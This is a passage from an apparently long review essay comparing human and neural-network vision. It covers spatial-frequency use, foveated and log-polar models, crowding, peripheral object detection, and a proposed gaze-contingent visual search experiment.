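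Masking shows at which frequencies noise harms recognition when people have the whole image, whereas the best blur shows which frequencies a model can lose while its errors become more like people's. A model may do without a band that people prefer, and people can do without it too. The blurred letters that Kwon and Legge describe are still readable, although they lack the frequencies around 3 cycles per letter that readers normally use. Each of these letters amounts to fewer than two samples in each direction. If each sample were either black or white, this would distinguish fewer than 16 patterns, too few for 26 letters, so readers must be using the shades of grey. Networks can also use faint differences in brightness, and may recover some of the detail at 28 cycles per image, where the blur keeps 15 per cent of the amplitude.

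Picture size explains only part of the gap. The benchmark's pictures were 3 degrees wide, while participants in the masking study used their own screens at unknown distances. A 224-pixel picture might be about 6 centimetres wide on a screen, which is 7 degrees from half a metre away. By the two-thirds law, a channel at 40 cycles per image in a 7-degree picture would move to about 30 in a 3-degree one. The original picture would need to have been about 39 degrees wide for the channel to move down to 17, where the blur keeps half the amplitude.

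Differences in contrast probably don't explain the gap. The masking study reduced its pictures to 20 per cent of their original contrast, which brings faint detail closer to the limit of visibility. That should have pushed people towards lower frequencies and made the gap smaller.

The frequency labels in the masking study are also uncertain. According to its supplement, the noise in the top band lay between 112 and 224 cycles per image, but a 224-pixel picture can hold at most 112 cycles along its sides, or 158 along its diagonal. The study made its bands with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way of splitting a picture into octaves, whose finest level would normally cover about 56 to 112 cycles per image. If it did here, each label marks the upper edge of its band rather than the centre, and the human peak was near 28 cycles per image. If the labels instead mark the lower edge, as the supplement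 implies, the peak was nearer 56 and the gap is wider.

The size of the gap also depends on which analysis of the masking data is right. The 2023 study found almost the same centre whether it fitted the average of all 14 people (39.6 cycles per image) or each person separately (39.1), but both fits used thresholds in whole steps. The 2026 preprint *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, described earlier, reanalysed the data without whole-step thresholds and put the centre between 14 and 19 cycles per image. The best blur keeps 40 to 60 per cent of the amplitude at those frequencies, so the two results largely agree if the later estimate is right, but most of the gap remains if the 2023 estimate is right.

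Exposure time should also matter, since people in the masking study could look for as long as they liked and those in the benchmark had 200 milliseconds. Longer viewing improves sensitivity to fine detail, which would shift the masking band to higher spatial frequencies. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer exposures because people then make fewer errors, and more of those errors come from lapses of attention, which no model could predict. With more than 200 milliseconds, people also start to move their eyes. They can then look directly at each part of the picture in turn, so blurring the whole image evenly no longer describes what they saw.

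## Models given a fovea and a periphery

*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes standard networks as structurally mismatched to human vision because they process the whole image at once, usually in a single pass. These networks have no point of gaze, so they have no direct equivalent of central or peripheral filtering. To make the comparison possible, researchers have built models that process the image in most detail around a chosen point, including some that select the point themselves.

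### The edge of a photograph

People usually put the subject in the middle of a photograph, so blurring everything else to imitate peripheral vision mostly removes detail from the background. The results of such filtering would therefore depend heavily on how people take photographs. Pramod, Katti and Arun (2018), in *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition*, cut patches from ImageNet pictures at several distances from the centre and measured the high and low spatial frequencies in each. Simple classifiers identified the object best from high frequencies in the middle and from low frequencies further out. The classifiers had the same resolution everywhere, so this difference came from the pictures.

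Blurring the edges of an image also removes detail that a network normally receives, and the same part of the image stays blurred. Human peripheral vision is already coarse, and the area it covers shifts as the eyes move.

### Blur and log-polar sampling

The simplest way to give a model a fovea is to choose a fixation point and blur the picture more with distance from it. Pramod and colleagues used a published formula for the contrast a person needs at each frequency and eccentricity. Setting that contrast to its maximum gives the finest visible frequency at e degrees from the gaze:

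f = 94 / (e + 2.3) cycles per degree

The formula puts the highest visible frequency at 41 cycles per degree at the point of gaze, 13 at five degrees away and 7.6 at ten. Ashraf and colleagues measured about 20 at ten degrees, so the formula may remove some detail that people can see. To apply the blur, a program makes several copies of the picture, each with half the resolution of the last, and takes each pixel from the copy that suits its distance from the point of gaze. Any existing model can use the resulting picture. For example, *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) used GPT-4o to describe scenes blurred around more than a hundred fixation points.

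Log-polar sampling changes the input itself by reading the picture at points on concentric rings around the fixation, with the same number of points on every ring and wider gaps between the outer rings. Hassler and colleagues use 64 rings of 64 points. At e degrees from the fixation, neighbouring points on a ring are 2πe/64, or about 0.1e, degrees apart. A grating needs at least two points per cycle, so the finest one the ring can carry has about 5/e cycles per degree. The samples form a square array that an ordinary convolutional network can process, but an object changes shape in that array when the fixation moves. Without prior smoothing, fine detail in the periphery also causes aliasing, which would complicate any test that removes frequencies.

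### Crowding

Both methods treat peripheral vision as a loss of resolution, but human peripheral vision is also limited by crowding. A letter that is easy to read on its own in the periphery can become unreadable when other letters surround it, even though it is as large and sharp as before. Blur mild enough to leave the lone letter readable would usually leave it readable among other letters too. According to *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024), most of the information loss in peripheral vision happens in the visual cortex, after the retina has sampled the image.

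Results from visual search pose a similar problem for explanations based on acuity. *Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System* (2021) points out that people usually find an item with a unique feature much faster than one defined by a combination of features, such as white and vertical. Finding two bars that form a T takes longer still. These differences remain even when the target is equally easy to tell from the other items in each case.

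Pooling models are designed to explain crowding. They divide the visual field into regions that grow with eccentricity, and keep only summary statistics of the texture in each region. A program then generates a new picture with the same statistics. This can take more than five hours with the Texture Tiling Model, which Harrington and colleagues used. People looking directly at these pictures perform tasks about as accurately as people who see the originals in peripheral vision.

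Blur removes high spatial frequencies, while pooling can keep fine texture at full strength but lose information about where its parts are. This effect of pooling resembles phase scrambling within small patches. A model with a blurred periphery could therefore lack detail that people can see there, yet still separate neighbouring objects better than people can.

### Whether human-like blur is best for recognition

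Pramod and colleagues asked whether the eye's pattern of blur, besides saving nerve fibres, is the best one for recognising objects. They trained six VGG-16 networks on about 500,000 ImageNet pictures, one with the pictures sharp and five with them blurred around the labelled object. For each of the five, they multiplied the rate at which human resolution falls off by a different factor, from 0.25 to 4. They then tested each network on new pictures with the same blur it was trained on.

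| Steepness of the blur | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 (human) | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on new pictures (%) | 50.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 48.0 |

The human profile scored highest, 1.4 points above the next best, but that lead could be chance variation between training runs. The formula implies that the two shallowest profiles leave a 224-pixel picture completely sharp when the object is in the middle. The first three networks in the table therefore trained on nearly the same pictures, yet their scores differ by up to 1.7 points.

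The result also depends on an assumed viewing distance, as with any picture given to a network. Pramod and colleagues tried five distances with human-like blur and chose 120 centimetres because it scored highest, which favours the human profile. They repeated part of the comparison at 90 centimetres, where the human profile again beat one steeper and one shallower profile. The correct category was among that network's top five guesses 72.0 per cent of the time, but the network trained on sharp pictures had managed 73.9. Human-like blur was therefore worse than no blur at this distance. On an ordinary monitor, a 224-pixel picture seen from 120 centimetres is also only about 2.5 degrees wide, so hardly any of it would be in peripheral vision. (The paper prints a pixel width ten times larger than normal, probably by mistake.)

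A weaker claim, that some foveation helps when a model can take only a limited number of samples, has better support. *FOVI* (2026) sampled pictures according to a model of how the retina maps onto the visual cortex, and varied how strongly the samples clustered at the centre. Networks with an intermediate degree of foveation classified pictures better than networks with none. Pramod's sharp and blurred pictures had the same number of pixels, so that experiment did not test how best to distribute a limited number of samples.

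The added blur did not help people, as one would expect if their eyes already produce it. When 58 people looked for animals in pictures shown for 100 milliseconds, they were right 94.9 per cent of the time with sharp pictures, 94.5 per cent with blur that followed the human profile, and about 93 per cent with a profile four times as steep.

### What foveated networks prefer

A foveated network might use different frequencies from an ordinary one, depending on how its periphery loses information. In *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, Deza and Konkle (2020) compared four kinds of input: nearly intact pictures, pictures with a texture-like periphery, pictures with a blurred periphery, and uniformly blurred pictures. They adjusted both kinds of blur until a standard index of visual similarity rated the blurred pictures as close to the originals as the textured ones. They trained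 ten networks of each of two designs on each kind of input to sort scenes into 20 categories, such as bridge, kitchen and waterfall.

The networks with a textured periphery classified scenes about as accurately as those given nearly intact pictures, and more accurately than either blurred group. The textured and nearly intact groups also did better on high-pass pictures, which keep fine detail, while the two blurred groups did better on low-pass ones. The networks with a blurred periphery were trained with a sharp centre, so a sharp fovea alone evidently didn't produce the advantage on high-pass pictures.

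However, the low-pass test favours the blurred groups, because these networks had trained on blur and their test pictures were already blurred before the filter was applied. Gaussian blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding 3 pixels of blur to a region that already has 5 gives only 5.8, while a sharp region goes from 0 to 3. Some of the apparent preference for low frequencies may therefore arise because the filter had less left to remove.

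Deza and Konkle also ran a swap test for location instead of frequency, putting one scene in the centre of a picture and another around it. Both foveated groups favoured the central scene more than the other two groups did. Their sharp region was always in the middle of the picture, whereas a person's moves around the scene with the eyes, so training could have taught these networks to rely on the middle.

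### Foveation and robustness

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) suggests that constant experience of coarse peripheral vision helps make people hard to fool. Its method, R-Blur, adds random noise to a picture, then blurs it and reduces its colour, both more strongly with distance from a fixation point. The fixation point is random during training. At test time, a program that predicts human gaze picks five fixation points, and the network combines its answers from all of them. The table gives results for ImageNet, including those for R-Warp, a rival method that samples the picture more densely near the fixation point.

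| Accuracy (%) | Clean pictures | Adversarial attacks | Noise, weather and other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3 | 0.1 | 33.6 |
| R-Warp | 67.7 | 2.2 | 32.5 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 43.5 | 34.2 |

R-Blur clearly made the network more robust but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by ten points. R-Warp also has a fovea but hardly helped against attacks, so foveation in general can't explain the gain. When Shah and Raj removed one component of R-Blur at a time, they found that the noise contributed most, followed by the eccentricity-dependent blur.

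They also tried blurring the whole picture evenly, which improved robustness very slightly and lowered clean accuracy. They take this as evidence that the blur needs to vary with eccentricity. But the even blur was almost as strong as the strongest blur at the edge of an R-Blur picture, so it removed much more detail overall. An even blur matched for the total detail removed, like Deza and Konkle's, would be a fairer control.

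### People and detectors in the periphery

Harrington and colleagues gave models and people a task based on the same peripheral information. They used the Texture Tiling Model to transform photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, as if every part of a photograph were the same distance from the point of gaze, either 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees. No person could see a photograph this way, but it removes the need to choose a fixation point.

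Ten people kept their eyes on a point at one of these distances from an object while two pictures appeared in turn. The pictures were identical except that the researchers had painted out the object in one, and the person said which picture contained it. Object detectors did the same task with the transformed pictures. A detector was right if its output showed more evidence of an object of any kind near the correct location in the picture that contained the object than in the other picture.

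Performance was measured as the eccentricity at which accuracy fell to 75 per cent, halfway between perfect and guessing. People reached that point more than five degrees further out than any detector. The detectors often did well at five degrees and then dropped quickly to chance, while people declined gradually. A few people also did the task looking straight at the transformed pictures. Their accuracy closely followed that of people using peripheral vision, so the transformation probably hadn't removed information that people were using.

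The detectors had not been trained on pictures like these, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their errors. Harrington and colleagues therefore trained a detector, Faster R-CNN, on both ordinary and transformed pictures. Its 75 per cent point moved outwards by almost five degrees, but people still did better. Its average precision, the standard detection score, rose from 4.2 to 12.7 at 20 degrees and fell from 36.7 to 33.8 on ordinary pictures. Training seems to have helped it locate objects more than identify them, because it did worse than the original detector when the researchers supplied the location and scored only recognition.

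Clutter made the task harder for people but had no strong effect on the detectors, even the trained one. Detectors may handle clutter differently from people. Or they may have failed so close to the centre, even without clutter, that adding it could not lower their performance much further.

### Models that choose where to look

None of the networks described so far decides for itself where to look. Hassler and colleagues' model, also called FoAViS, does. It starts at the centre of the picture, takes a log-polar glimpse and stores what it extracts in a map aligned with the scene. From the map it produces both an answer and a probability for each possible next fixation. During training, it receives a reward for each fixation equal to the resulting fall in its loss:

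reward = loss before the fixation − loss after it

With four glimpses per picture, the model learned different fixation patterns for classifying pictures and for labelling every region in them. Like people, it also tended not to return to places it had just looked at, although it was not directly rewarded for this. A model that learned to process images and choose fixations together did better than one trained with random fixations, even when the second model later used the first one's fixation policy.

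Other recent models come closer to human search. *Human Scanpath Prediction in Target-Present Visual Search with Semantic-Foveal Bayesian Attention* (2025) describes two, Gazeformer and HAT, that simulate a simplified foveated retina and predict where people will look for an object. Both were trained on recordings of human eye movements, which makes them less suitable for a filtering experiment, because a model can imitate people's fixations without depending on the information that guided them. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) reports human-like fixations in a foveated vision-language model that maximises its understanding of the scene, which makes it better suited to such an experiment.

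### A matched search experiment

Researchers could apply the four gaze-contingent conditions to a model of this kind. The search study by Cajar and colleagues is the natural experiment to match because its data are public.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1,024 × 768 pixels, 38.2 × 28.6 degrees | The same pixels, without shrinking |
| Low-pass cutoff | 1 cycle per degree | 38 cycles per picture width |
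| High-pass cutoff | 9 cycles per degree | 344 cycles per picture width |
| Filter window | 5 degrees around the gaze | 134 pixels around the current fixation |
| Task | See the target, then answer "present" or "absent" | Receive the target's picture, then answer or choose another fixation |
| Finding the target | Time until the first fixation on it | Number of fixations until then |
| Recognising it | Time from then until the answer | Number of further fixations |

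Image size matters a great deal. Shrinking the scenes to the usual 224 pixels would remove all detail finer than 2.9 cycles per degree, so the high-pass filter would leave almost nothing. The width of the visual field may also matter. In *The importance of peripheral vision when searching 3D real-world scenes* (David, Beitner and Võ, 2021), people searched rooms in virtual reality, and losing central vision impaired them only slightly, unlike in studies on screens.

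The model's own loss of detail has to resemble a person's before anyone adds a filter. At five degrees from fixation, FoAViS's present grid can carry only about 1 cycle per degree, while people can see up to 13 by Pramod's formula. A peripheral low-pass filter with a cutoff of 1 cycle per degree would remove almost nothing that the model could use, so the test would be bound to find no effect. Blur based on Pramod's formula would be a better start than the grid. Texture-like pooling would add crowding, which probably affects search in cluttered rooms. Harrington and colleagues showed how to make pooling practical by preparing a version of the picture for each eccentricity and stitching the versions together around any fixation.

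The model should learn the task from other photographs, since 120 scenes are too few for training. One copy should train only on unfiltered scenes and another on a mixture that includes all four filters, to show how much of any drop in performance comes from unfamiliarity with the filters. A third copy should have full resolution everywhere and be tested with the same moving filters. The scenes should appear in colour and in grey, and the scoring should include scenes without the target, to distinguish a model that reports the target cautiously from one that guesses.

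| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Peripheral filters delay finding the target and central blur impairs recognition, as in people | The task and the loss of detail with eccentricity are enough to produce the human pattern. If the full-resolution copy shows it too, the moving filter alone is enough |
| Peripheral filters have no effect | The model couldn't detect what they removed, or it searches without using its periphery. Blacking out the periphery would show which |
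| Accuracy falls but the model makes no extra fixations | It doesn't compensate as people do, so its accuracy measures the lost information more directly than theirs |
| All filters do harm, but not after training on filtered scenes | The harm came mostly from unfamiliarity or from detail that other frequencies can replace |
| A blurred periphery beats a high-pass one in colour but not in grey | Patches of colour guide the model's search, as Cajar and colleagues think they guide people's |

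Human fixation times are harder for a model to match than human accuracy. People responded to filters partly by lengthening each fixation, but a model that takes one processing step per glimpse has no fixation length. It would need to accumulate evidence gradually and have a rule for when to move on, like the counters in the Potsdam model of fixation times.

The experiment could also separate the effect of losing information from the effect of looking in different places, which is very hard to do with people. The researcher would record the model's fixations on an unfiltered scene, then force it to repeat them with the filter on. Any drop in accuracy would come from the missing frequencies alone. Comparing this accuracy with that of a free search of the filtered scene would show how much the model gains or loses by looking elsewhere. Using the public recordings, the researcher could instead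 have the model follow each person's fixations through the filtered scene, so that it receives roughly what that person saw.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Hassler and colleagues say their design would support visual search, but they did not attempt it. The closest work is the network in the corpus paper by Cajar and colleagues that predicts gaze but does not search for anything itself.
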